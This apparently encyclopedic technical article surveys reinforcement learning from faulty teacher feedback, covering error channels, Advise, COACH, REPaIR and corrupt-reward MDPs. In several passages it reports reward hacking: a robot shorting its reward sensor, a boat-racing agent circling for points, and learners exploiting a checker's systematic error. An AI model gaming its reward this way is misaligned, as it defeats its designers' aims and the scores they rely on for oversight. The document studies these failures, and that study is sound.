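# Reinforcement learning from erroneous teacher feedback: formal models of teacher error

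## Teachers, rewards and what counts as an error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, works out how to act by trying things and receiving a score for the results. The "teacher" is whatever supplies that score, such as a person with a button, a sensor, a program that marks answers or another trained model.

Teachers make mistakes. A tired person presses the wrong button, or a program that compares answers character by character rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". The learner usually has no other source of information about what its designer wants, so it learns from the mistakes too. The harm depends heavily on the kind of mistake. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Understanding why requires knowing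 what a learner can achieve when the scores are right.

### Learning from correct rewards

Most of the theory starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

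Suppose, for example, that a sweeping robot has two states, charged and flat, and two actions, sweep and recharge. Sweeping while charged earns a reward of 1 and leaves the robot flat. Sweeping while flat is slow, so it earns only 0.4, and the robot stays flat. Recharging earns 0 and leaves the robot charged.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The robot could sweep always, or it could alternate, sweeping when charged and recharging when flat. The two policies are compared by discounted reward, where a reward s steps from now counts γˢ times as much as one now, with γ between 0 and 1. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted total from that state onwards. With γ = 0.9, sweeping always from a flat battery is worth 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 + … = 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4. Alternating is worth 4.74 from the same state and 5.26 from the charged one, and no other policy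 does better from either. With γ = 0.5, sweeping always is better (0.8 against 0.67 from a flat battery), because the larger reward that follows a recharge is discounted too heavily to make up for the reward lost while recharging.

There is a second way to keep the total finite, which is to cut time into episodes of H steps and drop the discount. Over ten steps from a full battery, the best the robot can do is 5.4: five fast sweeps, four recharges and one slow sweep at the end. Sweeping always earns 4.6. The difference of 0.8 is the regret for that episode, and the regret over K episodes is the sum of such differences:

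Regret(K) = Σₖ (value of the best policy − value of the policy the learner used in episode k)

A robot that never learns has lost 800 after 1,000 episodes. For a robot that does learn, the sum grows ever more slowly.

For an MDP with S states and A actions, no learner can guarantee an expected regret below the order of √(H³SAK), a lower bound that Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, credit to Domingues and colleagues (2021). The algorithm UCBVI, from *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), came within logarithmic factors of this bound. It adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions that the learner has seldom tried, which encourages the learner to try them. Zamir and colleagues changed the bonus and removed the remaining logarithmic factors for large enough K. Because regret then grows with the square root of K, four times as many episodes only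 double the regret, and the average loss per episode halves.

The learner in that benchmark, the 2026 theorem, knows the reward function from the start and has to learn only the transitions, so the problem has no teacher. This is a mild simplification when the rewards are correct, because a single reward lies between 0 and 1 while the value of the next state can be as large as H, which makes the rewards easier to estimate. But when a faulty teacher supplies the rewards, assuming they are known leaves the teacher's errors out of the problem.

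An older guarantee does include the reward signal. In Q-learning the learner keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, its estimate of the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, with reward r and next state s′, it moves the entry part of the way towards what it has just seen:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)]

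The learning rate α sets how far each update moves a table entry. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates for each entry have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares (for example, 1/n on the nth try). Picking the action with the largest entry in each state then gives the best policy. The theorem does not bound how long convergence takes.

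### What a teacher can report

Numerical reward is only one form of feedback. The models of teacher error use five, and each can go wrong in its own way.

| Form of feedback | What the teacher reports | An error, in the robot's case |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical reward | A number for a step or a stretch of behaviour | 0.5 for a slow sweep worth 0.4 |
| Right-or-wrong label | A judgement on one action | "Wrong" for recharging a flat battery |
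| Advised action | The action to take | "Sweep" on a flat battery |
| Comparison | Which of two stretches of behaviour is better | Ten slow sweeps ranked above alternating |
| Pass-or-fail verdict | 1 or 0 for a finished task | "Pass" for a floor still dirty |

Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, sort teachers' signals by timing and content. Guidance concerns future actions, and feedback concerns past ones. Evaluative feedback grades an action, while corrective feedback also gives the correct action. Errors in these two kinds of feedback have different effects. If a robot has five possible actions, an evaluation that wrongly rejects a good action still leaves four others, while a false correction directs the robot to a specific bad action.

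The same error about the reward can affect each type of feedback differently. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated imperfect teachers by adding noise to the reward and then deriving the feedback from it. This noise shifts ratings up or down everywhere, but it reverses comparisons mainly when the two stretches of behaviour were nearly equal, so the comparisons the teacher is most likely to get wrong are also the ones that matter least.

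### An error as a channel

Let r* be the true reward, which the designer wants maximised, and r̃ the observed reward, which the teacher reports. An error model is a channel from r* to r̃, which gives the probability of each possible report for each true reward. In the simplest version, the distribution of reports depends only on the true reward. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) starts from this version.

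When both rewards are 0 or 1, two numbers describe such a channel completely. The false positive rate ρ₊ is the probability that the teacher approves something wrong, P(r̃ = 1 | r* = 0). The false negative rate ρ₋ is the probability that the teacher rejects something right, P(r̃ = 0 | r* = 1). A wrong action therefore earns ρ₊ on average and a right one earns 1 − ρ₋. One line covers both cases:

E[r̃ | r*] = ρ₊ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) r*

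The factor in brackets is the discrimination index J, also called Youden's index. It is the difference between the teacher's approval rates for right and wrong actions, and it equals 1 for a perfect teacher. A teacher with ρ₊ = 0.1 and ρ₋ = 0.3 approves right actions 70% of the time and wrong ones 10% of the time, so J = 0.6. A teacher who tosses a coin has J = 0, and so does one who approves everything (ρ₊ = 1, ρ₋ = 0), even though the second never rejects a right action. When J is negative, the teacher approves wrong actions more often than right ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), by Rad and colleagues, bases its whole analysis of noisy checkers on the sign of J.

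All of this assumes that r* exists and that someone has settled what it is. Gupta and Joshi point out that the choice of r* decides what counts as an error. Approving a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning, but not if the designer only wants correct answers. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that there may be no true reward function when the standard is taste. Researchers using formal models nonetheless assume a definite r* and evaluate the learner against it, whether or not anyone could compute it in practice.

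### Noise averages out, bias does not

Suppose a learner chooses between action A, which has a true reward of 0.6, and action B, which has a true reward of 0.5. Each time the learner tries an action, the teacher reports the true reward plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, which is five times the difference between the two true rewards. The learner tries each action n times and then prefers the one with the higher average reported reward.

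If the teacher is also biased toward B, the random noise in its reports stays the same, but its reports on B are 0.2 too high on average. B then appears to be worth 0.7, compared with 0.6 for A.

| Tries of each action | Chance of preferring B, zero-mean noise | Chance of preferring B, biased reports |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24% | 76% |
| 100 | 8% | 92% |
| 400 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The observed gap has a size of 0.1 in both cases, but with opposite signs. More data removes the noise, which helps the learner in the first case but hurts it in the second, where only noise could lead it to the right answer.

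Standard theory already covers the first case, in which errors have mean zero. Watkins and Dayan's learner receives a random reward whose mean depends only on the state and the action, and their proof relies on the data being unbiased. An error with mean zero doesn't change the mean reward, so their theorem still applies. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993) gives another proof, which requires only that the variance of each reward be bounded (the paper uses costs instead of rewards, which makes no difference). It therefore also covers normally distributed errors, even though a single reported reward can be far from the true one. These errors do slow learning, because halving the error of an average takes four times as many tries.

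The theorem also applies to the biased teacher, so Q-learning converges with probability 1 to the best policy for r̃. The learner keeps picking B and loses 0.1 in true reward each time, so its regret grows in proportion to time. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) makes the same distinction, noting that most methods tolerate a noisy reward but that a corrupt one may be a biased estimate of the true reward.

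Bias causes harm by changing the order of the options. If the teacher adds 0.2 to both A and B, A stays ahead by 0.1. Random flips of a 0-or-1 reward also introduce bias, but they multiply every gap between options by the same J, so the order stays the same as long as J is positive.

When a task involves a sequence of decisions, a small bias in the reward can cause a much larger loss. With γ back at 0.9, suppose the robot's teacher reports 0.5 for a slow sweep instead of 0.4. Sweeping on a flat battery for ever is now worth 5 by the observed reward, more than the 4.74 for alternating, so Q-learning settles on it. Its true value is still 4, so the robot loses 0.74. The loss is larger than the error of 0.1, which affects only one action in one state, because the robot collects the extra 0.1 at every step.

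### Random, systematic and adversarial error

A model of teacher error is defined by what the error may depend on, how much error is allowed, and what the learner knows about it.

Models measure the amount of error in units that can't be converted into one another. Some fix a rate, others the number of states in which the reward is wrong, and others a total over the whole of training. A 10% error rate over 1,000 labels means about 100 errors spread evenly, whereas a total of 100 errors could all fall on the first 100 labels, when the learner has no correct labels to compare them with. Models also differ in whether the learner knows the error rates exactly, only an upper limit, or only the general form of the error. The learner needs some assumption about the errors. Everitt and colleagues, who model errors as a fixed distortion of the reward in each state, proved that if every distortion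 is possible, no learner can avoid heavy regret in the worst case.

What the error depends on divides the field most deeply, and there are three main answers.

The probability of a random error depends only on the true verdict, and each error is independent of the others. The standard example is a simulated teacher who flips each label with a fixed probability. Metz and colleagues trace one with a 10% flip rate to early work on learning from human comparisons. Asking the teacher the same question several times and taking the majority answer reduces this kind of error. If a teacher gives the right label 80% of the time and errs independently, the majority of three answers is right about 90% of the time.

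A systematic error recurs because it depends on the state, the behaviour or the teacher's beliefs. For example, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates a short-sighted teacher, taken from an earlier benchmark, that gives the later steps of a stretch of behaviour more weight than the earlier ones. This teacher overrates a run that starts badly and ends well, and gives the same answer when asked again. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generalises this to errors that depend on any chosen feature of the behaviour.

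Systematic errors also mean that ρ₊ and ρ₋ may not be fixed properties of the teacher. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, observe that both rates stay constant during training under random error but can change under systematic error, because the learner may learn to trigger the error or avoid it. For example, a checker's only error might be to approve every wrong answer that contains a certain word. If 2% of the learner's wrong answers contain the word at first, ρ₊ is 0.02 and J is 0.98, so the teacher is nearly perfect by this measure. Once the learner puts the word in every answer, ρ₊ is 1 and J is 0, even though the checker hasn't changed.

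An adversary places errors wherever they do the most harm, limited only by their total amount, the corruption budget C. In the earlier example with actions A and B, an adversary with C = 10 could lower the reported rewards for A. Over n tries of A, this lowers its average by 10/n, which is enough to hide its true advantage of 0.1 over B until n reaches 100. A learner who picks B 100 times in the meantime loses 10 in true reward, the size of the budget. Few teachers intend harm, but the model is useful because a guarantee against the worst placement of C also covers every other placement of the same amount, including those nobody thought to describe.

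Some teachers don't fit neatly into any of the three categories. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) contrasts a teacher who flips comparisons at a fixed rate, regardless of difficulty, with one who errs mostly on close calls. The second teacher's errors are drawn independently each time, but they depend on how close the comparison is as well as on the correct answer.

More often, the problem is that nobody knows which kind of teacher they have. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) trains agents with a vision-based model that judges whether they have completed a task, and treats the judge's errors as random flips of a 0-or-1 reward, at fixed rates. Under that assumption, knowing the error rates is enough to correct the reward. Egashira and colleagues argue that judges built from language models often err systematically. If this judge consistently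 misjudges certain screens, its error rates will shift as the agents learn to produce those screens, and a correction based on the old rates will be wrong.

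## Teachers who call actions right or wrong (from 2006)

The obvious way for a person to teach a reinforcement learner is to control its reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested whether people who control the reward behave like a reward function. Eighteen people taught Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen with about 10,000 states, to bake a cake. Sophie learned by Q-learning, and people could send it a reward between −1 and 1 at any time.

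On average, 69.8% of a person's rewards were positive. Most people already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly, so Sophie's progress doesn't explain this. Some said in interviews that they expected the robot to learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may also have concluded that punishment was pointless, because a Q-learner shows no immediate reaction to it.

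People also rewarded actions that Sophie hadn't taken yet. They could attach a reward to an object by clicking on it, and 15 of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. They were apparently telling Sophie what to pick up next, but Q-learning applies a reward to the action just taken.

Seventeen of the eighteen teachers still taught Sophie the task, so these habits did little harm here, but they could do more elsewhere. Suppose a person gives a reward of 0.5 for every harmless step and 1 for finishing. With Sophie's discount factor of 0.75, wandering harmlessly forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.75) = 2, twice the reward for finishing at once. A learner can avoid this problem by treating "good" as a judgment of the action instead of a reward to add up.

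### The Advise algorithm

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) proposed an algorithm called Advise, in which the teacher labels some of the learner's actions "right" or "wrong". Advise describes the teacher with a single number, the consistency c, which is the probability that a label is correct. It assumes that the teacher knows the right action and that noise randomly flips some labels on the way to the learner. Both error rates equal 1 − c, so the discrimination index J is 2c − 1.

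For each action in each state, the learner takes the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, Δ. Suppose there are n₊ "right" labels and n₋ "wrong" ones. These labels have probability c^n₊ (1 − c)^n₋ if the action is right, and (1 − c)^n₊ c^n₋ if it is wrong. For a learner with no prior opinion, Bayes' rule compares the two, and the common factors cancel:

P(action is right) = c^Δ / (c^Δ + (1 − c)^Δ)

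Only the difference between the number of "right" and "wrong" labels matters, so two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones count the same as 102 "right" and 100 "wrong". Each additional net "right" label multiplies the odds that the action is right by c / (1 − c), which is 4 when c = 0.8.

If the teacher has twice called recharging right when the sweeping robot's battery is flat, then with c = 0.8 the belief that recharging is right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. If the teacher's real consistency is only 0.55, the belief should be 0.60.

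The learner also receives ordinary reward. Griffith and colleagues use a version of Q-learning that keeps a probability distribution for each table entry and uses these distributions to estimate how likely each action is to be best. Advise multiplies this probability by the one from the labels, then rescales the products to sum to 1. When there are several actions, Griffith and colleagues assume that exactly one is right, so praise for one counts against the others.

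Suppose the robot has seen little benefit from a full battery and, based on reward alone, estimates only a 30% chance that recharging is best. With c = 0.8, multiplying by the belief from the labels raises this to 87%. With c = 0.55, it rises only to 39%, so the robot will usually sweep. So overestimating c can change what the learner does, even when the labels are the same.

When c is known, labels are useless only at c = 0.5, and lower values cause no trouble. When c = 0.2, each "right" label divides the odds by 4, so the learner learns as much from this teacher as from one with c = 0.8.

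### Tests with simulated and human teachers

Griffith and colleagues used a simulated teacher so they could set both c and L, the probability that an action receives a label. The games were small versions of Pac-Man (a 5 × 5 grid with one ghost) and Frogger (a 4 × 4 grid with two cars). They compared Advise with three methods that turn labels into numbers. Reward Shaping adds the numbers to the reward, Action Biasing adds them to the value estimates when the learner picks an action, and Control Sharing sometimes picks the action using the labels alone.

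Each score is a method's gain in total reward over 300 episodes compared with learning without labels, as a share of the maximum possible total.

| Labels | Game | Advise | Action Biasing | Reward Shaping | Control Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, c = 1 | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Every action, c = 1 | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Every action, c = 0.55 | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.47 | −2.87 |
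| Every action, c = 0.55 | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.32 |
| Half of actions, c = 0.8 | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
| Half of actions, c = 0.8 | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

(The paper's table and text disagree about which settings belong to the c = 0.55 rows. The assignment here follows the text.)

Nearly random labels did not help any method much, but they barely hurt Advise, while they badly hurt some of the other methods in Pac-Man. The comparison favours Advise because Griffith and colleagues gave it the true value of c but tuned the other methods for perfect labels. Even so, Action Biasing did better than Advise in Pac-Man at c = 0.8.

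The right settings for the other three methods also depended on the size of the problem. In a larger Frogger game with 33,360 states, Advise still learned faster than the learner without labels, while the other three, with their settings unchanged, had almost no effect.

Griffith and colleagues then tested Advise with wrong values of c. When the true value was 0.8 and c was set to 0.55, Advise made so little use of the labels that it learned about as fast as without them. Setting c to 1.0 sped up learning in both games. They warn, however, that overestimates can lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare, because there are few later labels to outweigh an early mistake.

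Cederborg, Grover and colleagues replaced the simulated teacher with people in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015). They collected labels from 26 volunteers who watched videos of Pac-Man, and set c to 0.7 for every volunteer. On one board, learners averaged 462 points a game over 1,000 games with human labels, 444 with a simulated teacher and 426 with no teacher. On the other board, the averages were 413, 372 and 354.

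The people did better because the simulated teacher used only one winning strategy. It called any move outside that strategy wrong, even if the move could also win, while people accepted several good strategies. Griffith and colleagues had avoided this problem by slightly penalising every good action except one, so that each state had a single right answer.

### How many labels certainty takes

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of independent samples lands far from its expected value. For n labels on one action, it shows that the chance of a wrong or tied majority is at most exp(−2n(c − ½)²). Setting this to 1% gives

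n = ln(100) / (2(c − ½)²) = 2 ln(100) / J²

At c = 0.8 this is about 26 labels, and at c = 0.6 it is about 230. With a perfect teacher, one label is enough. Because J appears squared, halving it quadruples the number of labels.

Hoeffding's inequality overestimates these numbers, and exact binomial probabilities roughly halve them. If c is known, a learner can do better still by using the formula from Advise and stopping as soon as the probability that the action is right rises above 99% or falls below 1%.

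| Consistency c | J | Labels by Hoeffding | Labels by exact calculation | Average if the learner stops when 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 26 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 230 | 130 | 59 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 920 | 540 | 226 |

These numbers are for one action in one state. The larger Frogger game has 33,360 states and five actions, or 166,800 combinations. By Hoeffding's inequality, 93 labels per combination are enough to be 99% sure that every majority is right at c = 0.8, but that comes to about 15.5 million labels, which nobody would supply. A learner can need far fewer if it asks only about states it visits and learns the other choices from the reward.

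All of this assumes that the teacher's errors are independent. Cederborg and colleagues note that a person who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. If a teacher makes the same mistake ten times in a row, a learner that assumes c = 0.8 calculates odds of about a million to one in favour of the wrong answer.

### When nobody knows the consistency

A real teacher's c isn't known in advance, and real teachers don't comment on every action. In the study by Cederborg and colleagues, people stayed silent about 30% of the time, and Advise ignores silence. Robert Loftin and colleagues built a Bayesian model that uses it. According to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), the model adds parameters for how often a teacher gives explicit praise or criticism, and the learner can estimate them.

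Suppose a teacher judges actions correctly 80% of the time, and says nothing about 60% of the actions they judge right and 10% of those they judge wrong. They are silent after a right action with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5, and after a wrong one with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2. Silence therefore multiplies the odds that the action was right by 2.5, compared with 4 for an explicit "right". If the teacher spoke up mainly to praise, silence would be evidence that the action was wrong. Most tests of Loftin's approach used bandit problems, in which the learner makes a single choice with no later consequences.

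Another approach leaves out c and shifts the policy slightly towards each praised action and away from each criticised one. In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) measured how random errors affect such a learner when it receives a label after every step. The table gives the number of steps within which 99% of training sessions had succeeded.

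| Wrong labels | Sorting objects | Finding the way through a maze |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 503 | 393 |
| 10% | 892 | 871 |
| 30% | 4,065 | 5,681 |
| 50% | failed | failed |

Raising the error rate from 10% to 30% halves J, from 0.8 to 0.4, so the label count above predicts four times as many steps. Najar and colleagues measured 4.6 times as many in the sorting task and 6.5 times as many in the maze.

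A learner that has only labels is bound to fail when half of them are wrong. However, Najar and colleagues also tested a learner that received a correct reward along with the labels. In the maze, it still failed when half the labels were wrong, although the reward alone was enough to solve the maze in about 25,000 steps. The meaningless labels outweighed the reward. Advise, with c correctly set to 0.5, would have ignored the labels and learned from the reward.

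A correct reward can also help the learner find out which labels to trust. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) lets the error depend on the state and the action, so a teacher can be reliable in some places and consistently wrong in others. In one example, a camera judges whether a robot's gripper is moving towards a cup. The gripper completely hides the cup in 25% of positions, and the camera can then reject good moves.

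Their algorithm, REPaIR, filters the labels before another algorithm uses them. For each combination of state, action and label, it records the highest total reward of any episode that contained the combination. It then rescales these records so that the lowest so far is 0 and the highest is 1. A "right" label gets the rescaled record as its trust score, and a "wrong" label gets 1 minus that number. REPaIR keeps labels with high scores, reverses those with very low scores and drops the rest. Suppose the records run from −110 to 90, and the record for an action called right in some state is −105. The label's score is then 5/200 = 0.025, which is below the 0.05 threshold that the researchers used with Advise, so REPaIR reverses the label.

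Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested this on a simulated task of sorting objects into bins. They combined Advise with REPaIR, always assuming c = 0.8, and compared it with plain Advise at ten different values of c. When the teacher was right in only 40% of states, REPaIR beat all ten. When the teacher was right in every state, it beat six and lost to three. REPaIR also did better in a test with a real robot arm, but with five runs per method the difference was not statistically significant.

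REPaIR needs a correct reward function, but designers often turn to teachers because they don't have one. In *CANDERE-COACH*, Li, Das and Taylor (2024) use no reward function and report successful learning with up to 40% wrong labels. They first train a classifier on a small set of correct labels to predict the correct label for each action. As new labels arrive, the learner keeps those that fit the classifier's predictions and reverses some of those that fit worst. It then trains both the policy and the classifier on the resulting labels.

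The 40% figure applies to a scripted teacher whose errors are random flips, a learner that knows the flip rate, and initial labels that are correct. At 30% the method worked well in all three test problems, but at 40% its performance was unstable when balancing a pole on a cart and fell short of the success threshold when landing a spacecraft. When the initial labels also contained errors, the method handled error rates of 10% and 20%, but its performance began to deteriorate at 30%.

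The classifier can find random errors because only the correct labels follow a pattern. If a teacher always misjudged the same kind of action, the errors would also follow a pattern, and the classifier could learn it. Li and colleagues leave such errors to future work.

With several teachers, a learner can also use their disagreements to estimate how reliable each one is. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extends Advise to a group of teachers, each with an unknown reliability c. The learner uses its current estimates of c to estimate which actions are right, then uses those actions to re-estimate each teacher's c, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

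The four simulated teachers in their main experiments had consistencies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Suppose the best of them calls an action wrong and the other three call it right. If the learner has the correct consistencies, it computes the odds that the action is right as 4 × 1.5 × 0.43 / 9, or about 0.29. That is a probability of 22%, even though three of the four teachers approved. This is partly because approval from the teacher with a consistency of 0.3 counts against the action.

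A learner may not be able to tell from labels alone which teachers are misleading. If a state has two actions, a teacher who is right 80% of the time when the first action is best produces the same labels as a teacher who is wrong 80% of the time when the second is best. The learner needs other evidence, and Erskine and colleagues start their estimates from the policy learned from reward.

In a Pac-Man test where the true value of c was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, a learner that estimated c did well in every case. A second learner, which always assumed 0.8, did better than the first when that was correct but did poorly at the other three values.

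Erskine and colleagues also had the learner ask the teacher about the actions it was least sure of. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the learner controlled insulin doses, this method kept a virtual adult's blood sugar in the healthy range 88.6% of the time during training, compared with 80.4% when the learner asked about random actions and 60.6% with no teacher. In a taxi game with many good routes, choosing questions this way made almost no difference.

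### What a label refers to

These methods all count a label as wrong when it disagrees with the best policy. But whether a teacher is mistaken depends on what they meant. In 2015, Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to reach a house by staying on a path and keeping out of a garden (*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*). They watched single moves and responded to each on a scale from painful punishment (−1) to treats (+1).

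Ho and colleagues then added up the responses along a six-step loop that followed the path and led back to the start through the garden. For 36 of the 39 people the total was positive, with an average of 1.20. A dog that wanted as much reward as possible could keep circling and never go home. People did expect dogs to care about treats, since 92% said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. When 37 other people trained a single dog over eight simulated days, 24 of them still rewarded the loop.

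Almost everyone's feedback was wrong when treated as a reward function, but much of it was right when treated as comments on actions. One group of 17 people praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones, which fits Advise's model of a teacher. Another 17 praised any move that stayed on the path, even one that led away from the house. Advise would also count praise for moving away from the house as wrong, and asking again wouldn't help because the teachers would presumably repeat it.

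MacGlashan and colleagues found that the meaning of a label can also change as the learner improves. Their participants trained a virtual dog that walked a bad, mediocre or good route twice and then, in every case, took the mediocre route. On average, participants praised the first step of this last walk if the dog had been bad before (9.8 on a scale from −50 to 50) and criticized it if the dog had been mediocre (−18.3) or good (−10.8).

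Advise adds such labels together. If a teacher praises a mediocre step ten times early on and criticises it ten times later, Δ returns to 0. A method that estimates c from how often a teacher agrees with themselves would estimate that this teacher was guessing, even if they meant every label.

COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues propose and on which CANDERE-COACH builds, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage of an action:

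A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here π is the learner's current policy, V^π(s) is the value of state s under π, and Q^π(s, a) is the value of taking action a once and following π afterwards. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of 1 for a learner that always picks the worst, and −1 for a learner that always picks the best. Advantage also shrinks as the learner improves. For the sweeping robot with γ = 0.9, recharging a flat battery has an advantage of 0.14 while the robot always sweeps, and 0 once it alternates. A teacher who stops praising a habit the learner has mastered is therefore giving accurate feedback.

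After each action, COACH changes the policy's parameters in proportion to the feedback, making the action more likely if the feedback is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes, with one of the researchers as the teacher. They compared it with TAMER, an older algorithm that learns to predict a person's feedback and picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. They first gave TAMER many quick rewards for staying still near a ball. When they then gave it a single, smaller reward for the same behaviour, its prediction for staying still fell and the robot drove off. With COACH, any praise makes an action more likely.

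Random flips multiply COACH's average feedback by J, so with 40% wrong labels COACH still improves the policy, but at a fifth of the speed. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that a version of COACH without their filter could slowly learn to balance the pole with 40% wrong labels, given unlimited labels.

A teacher who misjudges the learner's current policy is a bigger problem for COACH. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the teacher can only estimate the policy by watching the learner. If the learner has already found the best route but the teacher thinks it still takes the worst one, the teacher will praise the mediocre route, and the policy will get worse each time.

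## Rewards that are always wrong in certain states (2017)

Everitt and colleagues modelled rewards that are wrong in the same way every time the agent visits a given state, so asking the teacher again doesn't help. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads the maximum. Another example is a real case from 2016, when Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained a program on a boat-racing game and it learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. The boat lost every race but scored about 20% more than a winning strategy would.

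The corrupt reward MDP is an ordinary MDP with one addition. Each state s has a true reward r*(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function f_s turns it into the reward that the learner observes:

r̃(s) = f_s(r*(s))

Where the sensor works, f_s leaves the reward unchanged. In the shower, f_s turns every reward into 1.

Regret is still the true reward lost compared with the best policy. The learner doesn't know which environment it is in, so Everitt and colleagues judge it by its highest regret across a class of possible environments.

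### The No Free Lunch theorem

If the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image.

The mirror image has the same transitions, but its true reward is 1 − r*(s) in every state, and its corruption function is f′_s(x) = f_s(1 − x). These two changes cancel out:

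f′_s(1 − r*(s)) = f_s(r*(s))

The learner therefore observes the same rewards and behaves the same way in both environments. If it collects a true reward of G over t steps in the original, it collects t − G in the mirror image.

Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could collect in the original. The policy that collects least there is the best one in the mirror image, where it collects t − m. The learner's regrets are then

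- in the original, M − G
- in the mirror image, (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the learner does, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. The largest regret any policy can have in the original environment is M − m. Applying the argument to the environment where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

For example, suppose a robot has 100 steps to spend in the kitchen, where its sensor reads 0.8, or in the shower, where it reads 1. In one environment, the kitchen reading is right and the shower is really worth 0. In the other, the shower reading is right and the kitchen is really worth 0.2. Each step in the worse room loses 0.8 in either environment, so a robot that spends all its time in one room could lose 80. The best it can do is split its time evenly and lose 40 either way. More time or computing power wouldn't help, because the two environments always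 produce the same observations.

### Limits on the corruption

Any positive result requires assumptions that rule out some kinds of corruption. Everitt and colleagues assume that the designers have ensured the rewards are correct in certain safe states, and that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. This limits how many states have wrong rewards, but not how wrong those rewards are. They considered assuming that observed and true rewards differ by at most a small amount, but none of their examples would satisfy that. The circling boat, for example, had a high observed reward and a true reward of 0.

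They also assume an easy environment, so that the learner can't fail for unrelated reasons. The learner can get from any state to any other and stay there for any length of time. High rewards are also common. For every threshold δ, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half have true rewards of at least 0.5 and at least a tenth have true rewards of at least 0.9. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that, outside toy problems, a learner can rarely stay in whichever state it chooses.

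### Why inferring the true reward is not enough

Even under these limits, regret can be close to the worst possible. Suppose a robot can stay in any of ten risky rooms, where its sensor reads 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1.0. It knows that at most two readings are wrong.

A learner that maximises observed reward moves into the room that reads 1.0. If the highest and lowest readings are swapped, this room is worth 0.1 and the room that reads 0.1 is worth 1, so the learner loses 0.9 at every step. With n risky rooms that read 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, the same swap gives an average regret of 1 − 1/n, and only two readings are wrong however large n is.

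The second learner treats the readings only as evidence. It starts with a prior, which gives each possible environment a probability, updates it by Bayes' rule and maximises the expected true reward. It may well give the 1.0 reading little weight. Once it has visited every room, further visits give it no new information, so it settles on the room with the highest expected true reward under its prior.

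Suppose the learner ends up favouring the room that reads 0.9. In one possible environment, again with only two wrong readings, this room is worth 0.1 and the room that reads 0.1 is worth 1. The learner can't tell this environment from the one it believes it is in, so it also loses 0.9 at every step. Everitt and colleagues proved that this can happen with any prior that ends up favouring a single room, as almost all priors do.

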